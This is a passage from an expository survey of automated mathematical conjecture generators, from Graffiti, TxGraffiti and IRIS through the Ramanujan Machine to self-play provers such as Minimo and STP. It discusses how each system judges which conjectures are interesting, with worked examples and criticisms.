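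The upper bounds *n* − δ and *n* − μ on α illustrate this. Here *n* is the number of vertices, δ is the minimum degree, and μ is the matching number, the largest number of edges that share no endpoints. Both bounds hold for every graph. A vertex in an independent set has at least δ neighbours, all outside the set, so α is at most *n* − δ. Each edge of a matching has at least one end outside the set, so α is at most *n* − μ.

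| Graph | *n* | δ | μ | α | *n* − δ | *n* − μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5-cycle | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Star *K*₁,₄ | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4-vertex path | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the program has stored only the first three graphs and has accepted *n* − δ. The bound *n* − μ passes the truth test but fails the significance test, because it is larger than *n* − δ for the triangle and equal to it for the other two graphs. If the user adds the path, the program accepts *n* − μ, which gives 2 for that graph while *n* − δ gives 3. It also keeps *n* − δ, which is still better for the triangle.

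The rejected bound, *n* − μ, was valuable because it equals α for every bipartite graph, which is a graph whose vertices split into two groups with edges only between the groups. This follows from a classical theorem of Dénes Kőnig. The star is bipartite, but *n* − δ is also exact for it, so the three stored graphs did not show the advantage of *n* − μ. The heuristic measures novelty relative to the stored examples, so the choice of examples partly determines what counts as new.

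The program's natural stopping point also depends on the stored objects, because it comes when, for every stored object, some bound gives the exact value. Larson and Van Cleemput illustrate this with lower bounds for the number of primes up to *x*, using only the numbers 5 and 16. The ninth expression adds the number of distinct prime factors of *x* to its number of divisors. This gives 3 and 6, both correct, so the program stops. But the conjecture fails at *x* = 6, where the bound is 6 and there are only three primes.

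Fajtlowicz dealt with such failures by adding counterexamples, usually one at a time. DeLaVina's program Graffiti.pc, which she wrote in 2000–2001, uses a small set of graphs for the significance test and can check truth on a much larger one. In one run, she used about 200 graphs to test significance and 40,000 to check truth. She was looking for lower bounds on the bipartite number, the largest number of vertices one can keep so that the remaining graph is bipartite. After about 70 hours, the list held 16 conjectures. For about 60 of the 200 graphs, no conjecture yet gave the exact value, so the program had not reached its natural stopping point.

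### Eighty papers and what they show

By DeLaVina's count, Graffiti's conjectures inspired about eighty papers and parts of five doctoral theses. Paul Erdős, Noga Alon, Béla Bollobás, Fan Chung, László Lovász and Paul Seymour were among those who worked on them.

One of Graffiti's best-known conjectures says that in a connected graph, the average distance between two vertices, counted in edges along the shortest route, is at most the independence number α. Fajtlowicz and Bill Waller proved a slightly weaker statement in 1986, and Chung proved the full conjecture in 1988. The Dalmatian version of Graffiti later produced the stronger conjecture that the average distance is at most half the bipartite number, which Pierre Hansen and collaborators proved. It is stronger because an induced bipartite subgraph consists of two independent sets and so has at most 2α vertices. The star in the table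 has an average distance of 1.6, for which Chung's theorem gives a bound of 4 and the newer result gives 2.5.

Other conjectures were false but still led to theorems. Graffiti proposed that the radius of a connected triangle-free graph is at most the number of vertices that have the most common degree. (The radius is the smallest number r such that some vertex is within r steps of every other vertex.) Shui-Tain Chen disproved this in 1988, then showed that it holds for trees, the connected graphs without cycles.

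The eighty papers are only weak evidence for the Dalmatian heuristic. At the time of DeLaVina's history, most of them concerned conjectures from the 1980s version of Graffiti, which didn't use the heuristic. Fajtlowicz said he didn't announce more conjectures because "I can't estimate their value" and because he didn't want to circulate too many trivial truths. His lists run to number 1,005, which suggests that many conjectures drew little response, though one paper can deal with several. There is no count of the conjectures he discarded.

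In 1990 Fajtlowicz's group ran Graffiti on polygons instead of graphs. One of its conjectures was that an angle bisector of a triangle is never longer than the median from the same vertex. According to Larson and Van Cleemput, none of the geometry conjectures led to any research. They argue that nobody had been looking for bounds on these lengths, while graph theorists already wanted bounds on α. If they are right, much of Graffiti's success came from the choice of invariants.

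### The same heuristic outside graph theory

Larson and Van Cleemput concluded from this that a discovery program should address questions mathematicians already have. Their example is HR's theorem about prime sums of divisors, which they say will not advance research unless someone already wants to know when such sums are prime. This requirement seems too strict, since some questions become interesting only after someone finds a surprising answer. But it gives the designer a workable rule, because the user can specify an invariant that people already want to bound.

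Their program, CONJECTURING, is a free package for the mathematical software Sage. It generates expressions in order of complexity, where each operation on two quantities, such as addition, adds two to the complexity, and each operation on a single quantity, such as a square root, adds one. At the mathematician Barry Mazur's suggestion, they also let the user put known theorems on the list of bounds before the search starts. The program then accepts a conjecture only if, for at least one stored object, it gives a better bound than all of those theorems. It therefore checks novelty against the literature, but only against the results the user has entered.

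The researchers deliberately tried fields in which they were not experts. In number theory, they asked for lower bounds on the number of ways to write an even number *x* as a sum of two primes. Starting from the single example *x* = 4, the program conjectured that this number is at least the number of decimal digits in *x* minus one. This would imply Goldbach's conjecture, and it held for every even number up to a million. But a conjecture stronger than Goldbach's is useful only if it suggests a proof, and none of the program's tests measure whether it does.

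A run related to the Riemann hypothesis went less well. The program looked for upper bounds on the gap between the number of primes up to *x* and a standard estimate of it, the logarithmic integral. It kept finding counterexamples and adding them to its stock, until it had 200 counterexamples and 71 conjectures. The limit on the number of conjectures had grown with the stock. Larson and Van Cleemput considered 71 too many for any expert to read, so they kept only the three bounds small enough to be relevant to the hypothesis. The first is that the gap is at most the number of binary digits of *x* minus the fourth root of the number of decimal digits. This is already false at *x* = 10,000, where the gap is about 16 and the bound is about 12.5.

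In graph theory, experts refuted many of the conjectures with larger graphs. The program proposed several bounds on the domination number, the size of the smallest set of vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour in it. Stephen Hedetniemi, who co-wrote the standard reference on the subject, disproved four of them with a single graph of 201 vertices. According to one of the four, the domination number is at most twice the diameter (the greatest distance between two vertices) minus one. His graph has diameter 4 but domination number 100.

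The method has also led to proofs outside the usual topics. In an extended abstract from 2017, Larson and Van Cleemput report a new theorem about Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular board. They also report several theorems about graphs that represent benzenoid molecules. They ran the program and proved the results themselves, so the theorems are little evidence of whether anyone else would have picked out the same conjectures.

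### TxGraffiti: counting equalities

Randy Davila's TxGraffiti, which dates from 2017, finds inequalities by optimization. *Automated conjecturing in mathematics with TxGraffiti* (Davila, 2024) describes how it bounds α. For each invariant *f* and each class of graphs, such as trees, the program looks for numbers *m* and *b* such that α ≤ *mf* + *b* for every stored graph in the class. Among these pairs, it picks the one with the smallest total gap between the two sides. With ten invariants and five classes, it can produce up to 90 bounds on a single target, counting both upper and lower bounds.

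TxGraffiti then ranks the conjectures by touch number, the number of stored graphs for which the two sides are equal. The idea is that a bound with many equalities leaves little room for improvement. This was the only ranking rule from 2017 to 2019. Its criterion differs slightly from that of the optimization, since the line with the smallest total gap may not pass through the most points.

Davila later added a version of the Dalmatian heuristic that works down the ranked list and keeps each conjecture that gives equality for some graph where no higher-ranked conjecture does. Fajtlowicz's version requires only an improvement. For a 7-cycle, α is 3, *n* − δ is 5 and *n* − μ is 4. If the 7-cycle replaced the path in the earlier table, Fajtlowicz's version would accept *n* − μ because it improves on *n* − δ, but Davila's would reject it because it does not equal α. The program's current documentation,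 TxGraffiti's *Dalmatian Acceptance Heuristic*, again describes a test that requires strict improvement.

Davila demonstrates the method on nine small graphs, where it reduces 18 upper bounds on α to two, *n* − δ and *n* − μ. The first equals α for seven of the graphs and the second for six. The program keeps *n* − μ only because of one graph, a tree with six vertices, where *n* − μ equals α and *n* − δ does not.

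TxGraffiti's best-known conjecture is that α ≤ μ for every regular graph (one whose vertices all have the same degree *r*) with *r* ≥ 1. Davila recalls in *Advancements in Research Mathematics through AI* (2023) that several mathematicians at first thought it was either obviously false or already known. He kept it to himself for months for the same reason. The conjecture was new, and Davila proved it with Yair Caro and Ryan Pepper. Craig Larson proved it independently.

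The proof is short. Let *X* be a largest independent set. Each vertex in *X* has *r* neighbours, all outside *X*, so any *s* vertices in *X* have *rs* edges leading out of *X*. Each vertex outside *X* is on at most *r* of these edges, so the *s* vertices have at least *s* neighbours in total. By Hall's theorem, every vertex of *X* can therefore be matched with a different neighbour. This matching has α edges, so μ is at least α.

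The theorem is useful because μ is easy to compute and α is not, but its touch number ranks it only ninth, with three equalities, in a list of 21 conjectures from the nine graphs. The top five are elementary or textbook facts, and two of these are the same inequality written in different ways. The next three are false. One of them, that α is at least *n* − δ for connected regular graphs, fails for the 5-cycle. The full version of TxGraffiti filters out known theorems, which would move the conjecture up the list, but a mathematician still has to recognise that it is better than the conjectures around it.

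Earlier versions of Davila's program combined several invariants and sometimes gave tighter bounds, but Davila found that mathematicians showed little interest in these bounds and preferred simple statements. He changed the program accordingly. We have only his impression of their reactions, but this is a rare case of a designer adjusting a measure because of how its intended readers responded.

TxGraffiti's publication record is less independent than Graffiti's. Davila lists eight notable conjectures that led to six papers, and he is an author of all six. The papers show that the program produces provable and publishable statements, but not how many graph theorists would have worked on the conjectures without his involvement.

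### IRIS: adding up seven scores

Davila, De Loera and colleagues (2025) tried to give inequalities a more complete score in *Inequality Ranking and Inference System (IRIS)*. They treat each stored object as a point whose coordinates are its invariants. A linear inequality is then a flat boundary with all the points on one side, and the touching points are those on the boundary. IRIS scores conjectures supplied by another program rather than generating its own.

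| Score | Calculation | Intended to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | touching points ÷ all points | sharpness |
| Rank | number of independent directions among the touching points ÷ number of touching points | diversity |
| Diameter | greatest distance between touching points ÷ greatest distance between any points | diversity |
| Proximity | 1 − average gap ÷ largest average gap of any conjecture compared | difficulty |
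| Angular novelty | difference in direction from the most similar accepted boundary | novelty |
| Binary significance | 1 if the bound is at least tied for tightest at some point, otherwise 0 | added information |
| Rational significance | share of points where the bound is at least tied for tightest | added information |

A filtering program called NUEVA MIRADA accepts a conjecture if its last four scores add up to at least 0.25. It then keeps the 100 conjectures with the highest sum of their first three scores. The user can change the weights, but Davila and colleagues used equal weights throughout.

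Some of the scores don't measure what their descriptions suggest. Proximity is meant to indicate difficulty, but it only measures how close a bound is to the data. The bound α ≤ *n* − δ can be very close even though its proof takes one line. Binary significance is supposed to be equivalent to the Dalmatian heuristic, but it accepts ties, so it would have accepted *n* − μ on the triangle, the 5-cycle and the star.

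The rank score has a more serious problem. It divides by the number of touching points, so it tends to fall as a bound becomes sharper, which works against the touch score. Davila and colleagues tested IRIS on four known theorems about three-dimensional polytopes, solids with flat faces. One of these, David Barnette's lower bound on the number of hexagonal faces, holds with equality for three polytopes in the data and gets the maximum rank score of 1. Another, about the number of corners, holds with equality for 495 of 496 polytopes and gets a rank score of 0.004.

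The theorem about corners still has the highest total of the four, 2.00. By this theorem, a polytope with three edges at every corner has at least 2*f* − 4 corners, where *f* is the number of faces. But Euler's formula shows that it always has exactly 2*f* − 4, so IRIS gives its highest score to an identity written as an inequality. The lowest total, 0.52, goes to the three-dimensional case of the famous Hirsch conjecture, which limits how many edges one may have to follow to get from one corner to another.

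IRIS also helped select a new conjecture about hexagonal faces. The conjecture is stronger than Barnette's theorem for any polytope with at least one pentagonal face, and five polytopes in the data attain its bound, compared with three for Barnette's. Yet its total score is just under 1, while Barnette's is 1.16, because its rank score is 0.8 rather than 1.

In graph theory, NUEVA MIRADA rediscovered several of TxGraffiti's conjectures. One concerns the zero forcing number, the smallest number of vertices that must be coloured at the start for the colour to spread to the whole graph. A coloured vertex passes on its colour when it has exactly one uncoloured neighbour. The conjecture is that, for connected graphs with maximum degree three, other than complete graphs, this number is at most α + 1, where α is the independence number. It ranked first when Davila and colleagues asked for relations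 between the two invariants. But they used the 335 graphs from TxGraffiti's website, so the agreement may be due more to the shared data than to the new scores. They did not compare IRIS with a ranking by touch number alone, or with mathematicians' ratings of the conjectures.

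## The Ramanujan Machine: formulas for constants selected by numerical agreement, 2019–2025

Checking an inequality on stored graphs can refute it but gives only weak evidence that it is true. An equation between two numbers allows a much stronger test, because a computer can calculate both sides to as many digits as needed, and the two sides of a false equation will almost never agree to many digits. Ido Kaminer's group at the Technion in Israel built a conjecture generator that uses this test and named it after Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who wrote down many formulas without proving them. Gal Raayoni and colleagues first described the program in *The Ramanujan Machine* (2019). *Nature* published a revised version in 2021 as *Generating conjectures on fundamental constants with the Ramanujan Machine*.

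### Continued fractions with a pattern

The program looks for continued fractions, which have the form

*a*₀ + *b*₁/(*a*₁ + *b*₂/(*a*₂ + *b*₃/(*a*₃ + …)))

In a polynomial continued fraction, *a*ₙ and *b*ₙ are polynomials in *n* with integer coefficients. For example, *a*ₙ = *n* + 3 and *b*ₙ = −*n* give one of the project's formulas:

*e* = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − …)))

Cutting the fraction off after the 5 leaves 3 − 1/(4 − 2/5) = 3 − 1/3.6, or about 2.7222. The first five approximations are 3, 2.75, 2.7222, 2.71875 and 2.71833, and *e* is 2.71828 to five decimal places.

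The other side of the equation can be any simple expression in a constant, such as 4/(π − 2). Besides *e* and π, the targets included ζ(3) = 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + … and Catalan's constant, *G* = 1 − 1/9 + 1/25 − 1/49 + …. Number theorists want good formulas for such numbers partly because a formula can help prove that a number is irrational, meaning that it is not a ratio of two whole numbers. In 1978 Roger Apéry used a polynomial continued fraction to prove that ζ(3) is irrational, but nobody has proved the same for *G*.

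### Two ways to search

The first method, meet-in-the-middle, avoids comparing every expression with every continued fraction. The program calculates many expressions in the chosen constant to about ten digits and stores the values in a table. It then calculates continued fractions one at a time and looks up each value in the table. When it finds a match, it recalculates both sides to many more digits and keeps the pair only if they still agree. The *Peer Review File* (2021) that *Nature* released with the paper reports that a typical table of 10⁸ expressions took about ten minutes to build on an ordinary computer, and a search through 10⁷ continued fractions took about another ten. The longest search lasted four days.

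The second method, Descent&Repel, treats the coefficients as unknowns and tries to reduce the squared difference between the two sides to zero. This is easy if the unknowns can be any real numbers, because the equation imposes only one condition. With two unknowns, the solutions form curves, and the hard part is finding a point on a curve where both unknowns are integers. The program starts from many points and moves each one in a direction that reduces the error. It pushes the points apart so that they don't all end up in the same place, then alternates between reducing the error and pulling the unknowns towards integers.

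Most starting points never reach an integer solution, and Raayoni and colleagues ran this method mostly with only two unknowns. The method is also a poor guide because an integer point with a tiny error is usually useless as a conjecture, and there is no reason to expect a true formula nearby.

### What agreement is evidence of

A match to enough digits is evidence for a formula because chance agreement is unlikely. Two unrelated numbers between 0 and 1 agree to ten digits about once in 10¹⁰ tries, so a search through 10¹² pairs should produce around 100 accidental matches. At 50 digits, the expected number falls to 10⁻³⁸. The sizes in the *Peer Review File* give 10¹⁵ pairs, which should produce about 100,000 accidental matches at ten digits but still practically none at 50.

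This argument depends on wrong pairs behaving like random ones, and a few don't. For example, *e* to the power π√163 is not a whole number but lies within 10⁻¹² of one, for reasons that number theorists understand. Checking more digits exposes such cases, and one of the referees called the program's conjectures "virtually certain" before anyone had proved them.

None of this bears on whether a formula is interesting. Doubling every *a*ₙ in the formula for *e* and multiplying every *b*ₙ by four gives

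2*e* = 6 − 4/(8 − 8/(10 − 12/(12 − …)))

This agrees with 2*e* to any number of digits and adds nothing to the original. The original isn't especially deep either. Its successive approximations differ by 1/4, 1/36, 1/288 and in general by 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 1)!), which equals

1/(*n* · *n*!) − 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 1)!) − 1/(*n* + 1)!

In the sum over all *n*, the first two terms cancel except for an initial 1, and the last terms add up to *e* − 2. The fraction therefore equals 3 − (1 − (*e* − 2)), which is *e*. It is a rearrangement of the textbook series *e* = 1 + 1 + 1/2! + 1/3! + ….

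Any bias in the program toward interesting formulas came from the limits of its search. Its designers chose constants that mathematicians already cared about, and they kept the polynomials short because longer ones would have taken too long to enumerate. A match therefore linked a short formula to a famous number, which is often surprising. Fajtlowicz's choice of invariants similarly biased Graffiti toward interesting conjectures.

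### New, known or soon proved

Raayoni and colleagues called a result "known" if they had found it or an equivalent in the literature, and "new" if they hadn't. The label "new" was provisional. The Ramanujan Machine website lists one formula dated March 2021, with a note that the team found an equivalent a month later in the appendix of a book on continued fractions by Lisa Lorentzen and Haakon Waadeland.

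By February 2021 the program had produced more than 100 conjectures and people had proved several dozen, according to Live Science's *New AI 'Ramanujan Machine' uncovers hidden patterns in numbers*. People proved the simpler ones, including many for π, within weeks or months. Robert Dougherty-Bliss and Doron Zeilberger proved some of these with an algorithm that also generalized them to infinite families. The conjectures about ζ(3), π² and Catalan's constant remained unproved for longer, and Raayoni and colleagues considered these their important results.

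Proofs of the program's conjectures have continued to appear. In *A Formal Proof of a Continued Fraction Conjecture for π*, Wang (2026) proved a class of its formulas for π/4 by writing them as ratios of hypergeometric functions, a family of infinite series that Gauss studied two centuries ago. The proof supports the main complaint about the project, that its discoveries follow from old theory.

### "Intellectual fraud"

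The number theorist Frank Calegari made that complaint within weeks of the first version, in a July 2019 blog post, *The Ramanujan Machine is an intellectual fraud*. Zeilberger (2021), in *The Ramanujan Machine is a Harbinger of Mathematics becoming a Science again*, summarizes the charges without naming Calegari: there was "nothing new", and everything followed from Gauss and Euler. Others objected mainly to the publicity. In Selsam's discussion thread *Ramanujan Machine* (2021), the mathematician Johan Commelin found the work interesting but said that the hype had caused resentment, and he worried that it would turn mathematicians against using AI in research.

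Zeilberger replied that a program with no prior knowledge had rediscovered results that had taken Euler and Gauss some effort. He added that Calegari had picked a conjecture labelled "unproved" and proved it with fairly sophisticated analysis, which he took as evidence that the conjecture was far from trivial. The proof did take work, but a routine statement can need a long proof. When another critic objected that the formulas gave no insight, Zeilberger answered "Perhaps", and defended the method instead.

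Referee 1 for *Nature* put the objection more precisely in the *Peer Review File*, writing that the search space was small enough for exhaustive search to work well, unlike in most of mathematics, and that many of the "new and proven" formulas, such as the one for 4/(π − 2), were special cases of Gauss's continued fraction. Raayoni and colleagues largely conceded the second point. They changed their definitions to acknowledge that some results were easy to derive, but still called them new because nobody had published them in that form. They answered the first point by saying that polynomial continued fractions cover a wide range of functions, including the trigonometric ones. The other three referees recommended publication.

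Referee 1 also suggested looking for formulas that calculate constants more efficiently, which led to the paper's best evidence of value. For Catalan's constant, the group considered sequences of fractions *p*/*q* whose error is below 1/*q*^μ. A larger μ means better accuracy for the size of the denominator, and a sequence with μ above 1 would prove the constant irrational. The best proved μ for an explicit sequence was about 0.524, and others had conjectured 0.554, while the group reached about 0.567.

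That is still far from 1, but it was progress by a measure number theorists already used. The continued fractions behind these records are extremely long. Some contain polynomials of degree above 20 with coefficients of more than 30 digits, so selecting for short and surprising formulas would have excluded them. The group built them from a pattern that connected several of the program's simpler formulas for *G*.

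### Selecting without a constant

A search by matching can recognize only the constants and expressions it has stored. For ζ(5), the polynomials of interest have degrees 5 and 10. If their 17 coefficients range from −10 to 10, there are 21¹⁷, or about 3 × 10²², candidate fractions, and the program would have to compare each with a long list of expressions. Slides for *Unsupervised Discovery of Formulas for Mathematical Constants*, by Shalyt, Seligmann and colleagues, who also belong to the project, carry the heading "The Numerical Limit is a Bad Metric". The group instead sorts formulas by how they converge.

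Elimelech, David and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm-assisted discovery of an intrinsic order among mathematical constants*, had already found one such property in the program's earlier output. Cutting off a continued fraction after *n* levels gives a ratio whose numerator and denominator normally grow about as fast as a power of *n* factorial. But in the known formulas for constants such as π and ζ(3), the two numbers share such large factors that after cancellation they grow only exponentially. Elimelech and colleagues call this factorial reduction. It is very rare among polynomial continued fractions, so a program can test for it first and then look for a matching constant.

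Each computer could now check its share of the fractions independently. Volunteers supplied more than 5,000 computers for the search. The search found hundreds of formulas for well-known constants, and the group also stored fractions that passed the test but matched no constant on its list.

The search no longer required a formula to equal a famous number, only to behave like the formulas that do. Elimelech and colleagues say that this new rule is itself a conjecture. They report that every earlier formula they examined has the property, but the fraction for *e* with terms 3, 4, 5, … cannot have it. That fraction converges so fast that, if its denominators grew only exponentially, it would approximate *e* better than a known theorem allows. A search using this test alone would miss one of the project's early results.

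### Conservative matrix fields

With so many formulas, the researchers could see patterns that no single formula revealed. They found whole families of continued fractions for ζ(3) that differed only in the value of one parameter. To connect them, they wrote each level of a fraction as a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (0, *b*ₙ) and (1, *a*ₙ). Multiplying these matrices in order gives the successive approximations. The fractions of the ζ(3) family then form the horizontal lines of a grid, with position *x* along the line and parameter *y* as the height. A step to the right multiplies by the first of these matrices, and a step upwards by the second (semicolons separate the rows):

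*M*_X(*x*, *y*) = [0, −*x*⁶ ; 1, *x*³ + (*x* + 1)³ + 2*y*(*y* − 1)(2*x* + 1)]

*M*_Y(*x*, *y*) = [−(*x* − *y*)(*x*² − *xy* + *y*²), −*x*⁶ ; 1, (*x* + *y*)(*x*² + *xy* + *y*²)]

The order of the steps makes no difference. Going right and then up from the point (1, 1) gives

[0, −1 ; 1, 9] × [−3, −64 ; 1, 21] = [−1, −21 ; 6, 125]

and going up and then right gives

[0, −1 ; 1, 6] × [0, −1 ; 1, 21] = [−1, −21 ; 6, 125]

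Elimelech and colleagues call a grid with this property a conservative matrix field, by analogy with conservative force fields in physics, where the work done depends only on a path's endpoints. Different directions through the grid give different formulas for the same constant.

To approximate ζ(3), one multiplies these products on the left by the starting matrix [1, 1 ; 0, 1] and divides the lower right entry by the upper right one. Moving only to the right reproduces the ordinary sum, so four steps give 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + 1/125, or about 1.1857. Four steps that alternate between right and up give 1.2020568, compared with the true value of 1.2020569…. The diagonal also contains the sequence Apéry used to prove that ζ(3) is irrational.

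The same field can produce different constants from different starting points. Shifting the start by half a unit connects π with √2 in one field, and similar shifts connect ζ(3) with π³ and ζ(2) with Catalan's constant. Elimelech and colleagues conjecture that a single field can generate all the continued fractions for a given constant.

### Unifying the published formulas for π

Raz, Shalyt and colleagues (2025), in *From Euler to AI*, tested this idea on the literature. They extracted 278 million mathematical expressions from 455,050 papers and found that 121,662 of the expressions contained the symbol π. Language models narrowed these to 3,367 that seemed to calculate π, sorted them by type, and translated the series and continued fractions into code. Running the code confirmed 385 formulas. They checked the values numerically because the models sometimes misread them.

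To compare formulas, the program rewrites each one as the simplest recurrence that generates it, which reduced the 385 formulas to 153 recurrences. It then looks for pairs that converge similarly and tries to prove them equivalent. If *A*(*n*) and *B*(*n*) are the matrices of the two formulas, a proof consists of a third matrix *U*(*n*) such that *A*(*n*)*U*(*n* + 1) and *U*(*n*)*B*(*n*) are the same up to a common factor. The program calculates *U*(*n*) numerically for successive *n*, fits a formula to the values, and checks that the formula works for every *n*.

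One of the pairs it connected was the Ramanujan Machine's

4/(π − 2) = 3 + 3/(5 + 8/(7 + 15/(9 + …)))

and a continued fraction that Gauss published in 1813,

4/π = 1 + 1/(3 + 4/(5 + 9/(7 + …)))

Their matrices are *A*(*n*) = [0, *n*(*n* + 2) ; 1, 2*n* + 3] and *B*(*n*) = [0, *n*² ; 1, 2*n* + 1]. A matrix that works is *U*(*n*) = [3*n* + 2, −*n*² ; −1, *n*]. Multiplying out gives

*A*(*n*)*U*(*n* + 1) = (*n* + 2) × [−*n*, *n*(*n* + 1) ; 1, *n* + 1]

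*U*(*n*)*B*(*n*) = *n* × [−*n*, *n*(*n* + 1) ; 1, *n* + 1]

The project's own software confirmed what Referee 1 said about 4/(π − 2). It also found links that are much harder to see, such as one between a series Ramanujan published in 1914 and a 2020 series with ten-digit coefficients.

Raz and colleagues proved relations between 360 of the 385 formulas (94 percent) and derived 166 (43 percent) from a single three-dimensional matrix field. Many of the 385 are duplicates in different notation, so counting the 153 recurrences is fairer. The program related 136 of these and derived 81 from the field. These figures cover only formulas that the language models recognized and translated correctly, almost all of which are series or continued fractions.

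### Unification compared with surprise

Unification seems a better sign of value than surprise. The formula for 4/(π − 2) no longer looks remarkable once one knows its connection to Gauss's. The matrix field compresses a long list of separate identities into a few matrices, and it becomes more impressive with each formula it explains. Raz and colleagues also used the field to generate 1,693 formulas for π. When they adjusted for the length of each step through the grid, the best of these converged twice as fast as any published formula they had placed there.

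There are two reasons for caution. First, a framework can cover many formulas simply because it is very general. Euler found a way to turn any infinite series into a continued fraction, but applying it to a particular series may reveal little about the constant. The matrix fields are more informative, because a change of direction can greatly improve a formula, and the ζ(3) field leads to a theorem that mathematicians already valued highly. Second, older theory may account for part of their success. Hitin (2026) labels matrix fields by the hypergeometric functions they come from, starting with the type Gauss studied, so Calegari could reasonably say that much of this structure was already implicit in classical work.

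The other problem is that unification is hard to use for steering a program. It rewards the matrix field but makes each formula inside it less novel, so a conjecture generator can't use it to decide which single formula to keep. It also requires a large collection of formulas. People, not the program, noticed the families that led to matrix fields, and they could do so because the project had stored thousands of formulas that few mathematicians would have wanted individually. A stricter filter for surprise might have removed the formulas that made those families noticeable.

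A matrix field also raises the original selection problem again, because it contains infinitely many directions and each can give another formula. In slides, Hitin divides the fields into regions, called shards, and asks "Which Shards are interesting?" Hitin proposes sampling each region and checking whether its formulas converge to a constant, along with other attributes.

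## Self-play provers: difficulty as the measure of a good problem, 2024–2026

Colton, Fajtlowicz and Kaminer's group built conjecture generators for mathematicians, who would read the output and decide what to prove. Since 2024, several researchers have built generators to give an automated prover problems to practise on. This is a form of self-play, best known from Go, in which a program improves by setting itself tasks. A conjecturer proposes statements, a prover tries to prove them, and both learn from the outcome.

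Provers run out of suitable problems to train on. In the usual training method, expert iteration, a prover attempts every statement in a fixed collection, a proof assistant checks the attempts, and the prover trains on the correct ones before trying again. Once it has proved the easy statements, it learns very little from the rest. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) describes a prover at this stage that made 2.5 million attempts to prove about 79,000 unproved statements. Only 131 of the attempts were correct.

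A prover learns little from a statement it can always prove, so a good conjecture for training is one it can barely prove. This is easy to measure by letting the prover try several times and counting its successes. The measure requires no theory of what mathematicians like, and it gets stricter automatically as the prover improves. It may also indicate more than a statement's value for training. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a discovery program should count a theorem as new only if it isn't easy to prove from what the program already knows.

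### Minimo: problems from the axioms alone

Minimo, which Poesia, Broman and colleagues presented in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), starts with the axioms of an area of mathematics and a language model with random weights. Such a model would write gibberish on its own, so at each step Minimo lets it choose only from symbols that could still lead to a well-formed statement. After "*a* ∗" in group theory, for example, the next symbol has to begin an expression for a group element, so the model can't write an equals sign. Every conjecture is therefore well-formed even before training, though it may well be false.

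The same model guides the search for a proof. The search builds a tree with the conjecture at the root and a branch for each possible step, and the model estimates which branches are most worth exploring. If the search succeeds, Minimo scores the conjecture's difficulty by how low a probability the model gave the proof. Suppose a proof has three steps, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, whose natural logarithm is −4.6. A proof with two steps at 0.9 each has a probability of 0.81 and a logarithm of −0.2, so the first conjecture counts as much harder. Minimo then trains the model to write conjectures that are provable but hard by this score.

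Many of Minimo's proof searches fail, especially early on, but it still learns from them. A search for a proof of one statement usually proves others along the way. Minimo relabels the search record, treating a statement it reached as the original goal and the path to it as the proof. This gives the prover correct proofs to learn from and the conjecturer more examples of provable statements.

Poesia and colleagues tested Minimo in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. Over five rounds of training, it posed harder conjectures and got better at proving them, without human proofs to imitate. But its library stays fixed, so it can't introduce new definitions. AM could define numbers with exactly two divisors as a concept and build on it, whereas Minimo would have to spell out the property every time.

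A weakness of the difficulty score is that a long proof can count as hard even when none of its steps is surprising. A routine proof of ten steps, each with a probability of 0.6, has a likelihood of 0.006, which makes it harder by this score than the three-step proof above. The simplest way to make a conjecture harder by this score is therefore to make it longer. In group theory, for instance, multiplying part of any equation by the identity element adds a step to its proof. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, observe that Minimo's conjectures did become longer and more complicated rather than deeper.

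### One round of STP

Dong and Ma brought self-play to Lean and to Isabelle, another proof assistant. Their system, STP (Self-play Theorem Prover), uses one language model, already trained on some mathematics, as both conjecturer and prover. Before self-play begins, they train the model to make conjectures using human-written libraries such as Mathlib. They find two theorems in the same file whose proofs use the same lemma, show the model the lemma and the earlier theorem with its proof, and train it to write the later theorem. The model's first conjectures are therefore shaped by how people arranged theorems in their files.

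Self-play in Lean centres on LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 problem statements, without proofs, that software translated from ordinary mathematical language. STP takes the statements it has already proved as seeds, picks a lemma from each proof, and asks the conjecturer for a related statement. It omits the lemma from some requests to give the conjecturer more freedom. It also limits each lemma to a tenth of the requests, because a few, such as the fact that squares are never negative, would otherwise dominate.

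The prover then makes 32 attempts at each new conjecture and at each LeanWorkbook statement it has not yet proved. There are never more conjectures than unproved statements, so at least half the attempts go to the LeanWorkbook statements. The prover trains on correct proofs of both conjectures and statements.

The conjecturer trains on a much smaller selection. STP keeps only the conjectures that the prover proved in one to eight of its 32 attempts. Requiring at least one proof excludes false statements and those too hard for the prover. The proof must also use the lemma in the request, which keeps the conjecture related to its seed.

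Dong and Ma then filter the conjectures for what they call elegancy. They divide the length of the shortest correct proof by the length of the conjecture, a ratio that other researchers have used as a measure of interest in its own right, and discard the lowest fifth. Conjectures that are long relative to their proofs score low. For example, a 200-character conjecture with a 50-character proof scores 0.25. Because the cutoff is relative, the filter still removes only a fifth of the conjectures if all of them become more cluttered.

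The last step deals with repetition. In early experiments, most conjectures were about algebraic manipulation after several rounds, even when the seeds came from number theory. Dong and Ma attribute this partly to the large number of inequalities in LeanWorkbook. STP matches each unproved statement to the conjecture most similar to it in the model's internal representations, then gives more weight to conjectures with more matches. For example, with six unproved statements and three conjectures, a conjecture with four matches gets a weight of 2, one with two matches gets 1, and one with none gets 0. STP caps weights at about 3.

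The matching steers STP's conjectures toward a collection of human problems, which the pass rate can't do because it measures only difficulty. Dong and Ma also used the matching to aim the Lean run at standard tests. After 24 rounds, they let each practice problem from two benchmarks match 128 conjectures instead of one.

STP was an attempt to find an algorithm that could improve indefinitely without more data. It can generate problems for as long as it runs, but it matches them to problems that people have already written. If the prover solved all of those, STP would have no targets left.

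### Results, and the provers that overtook STP

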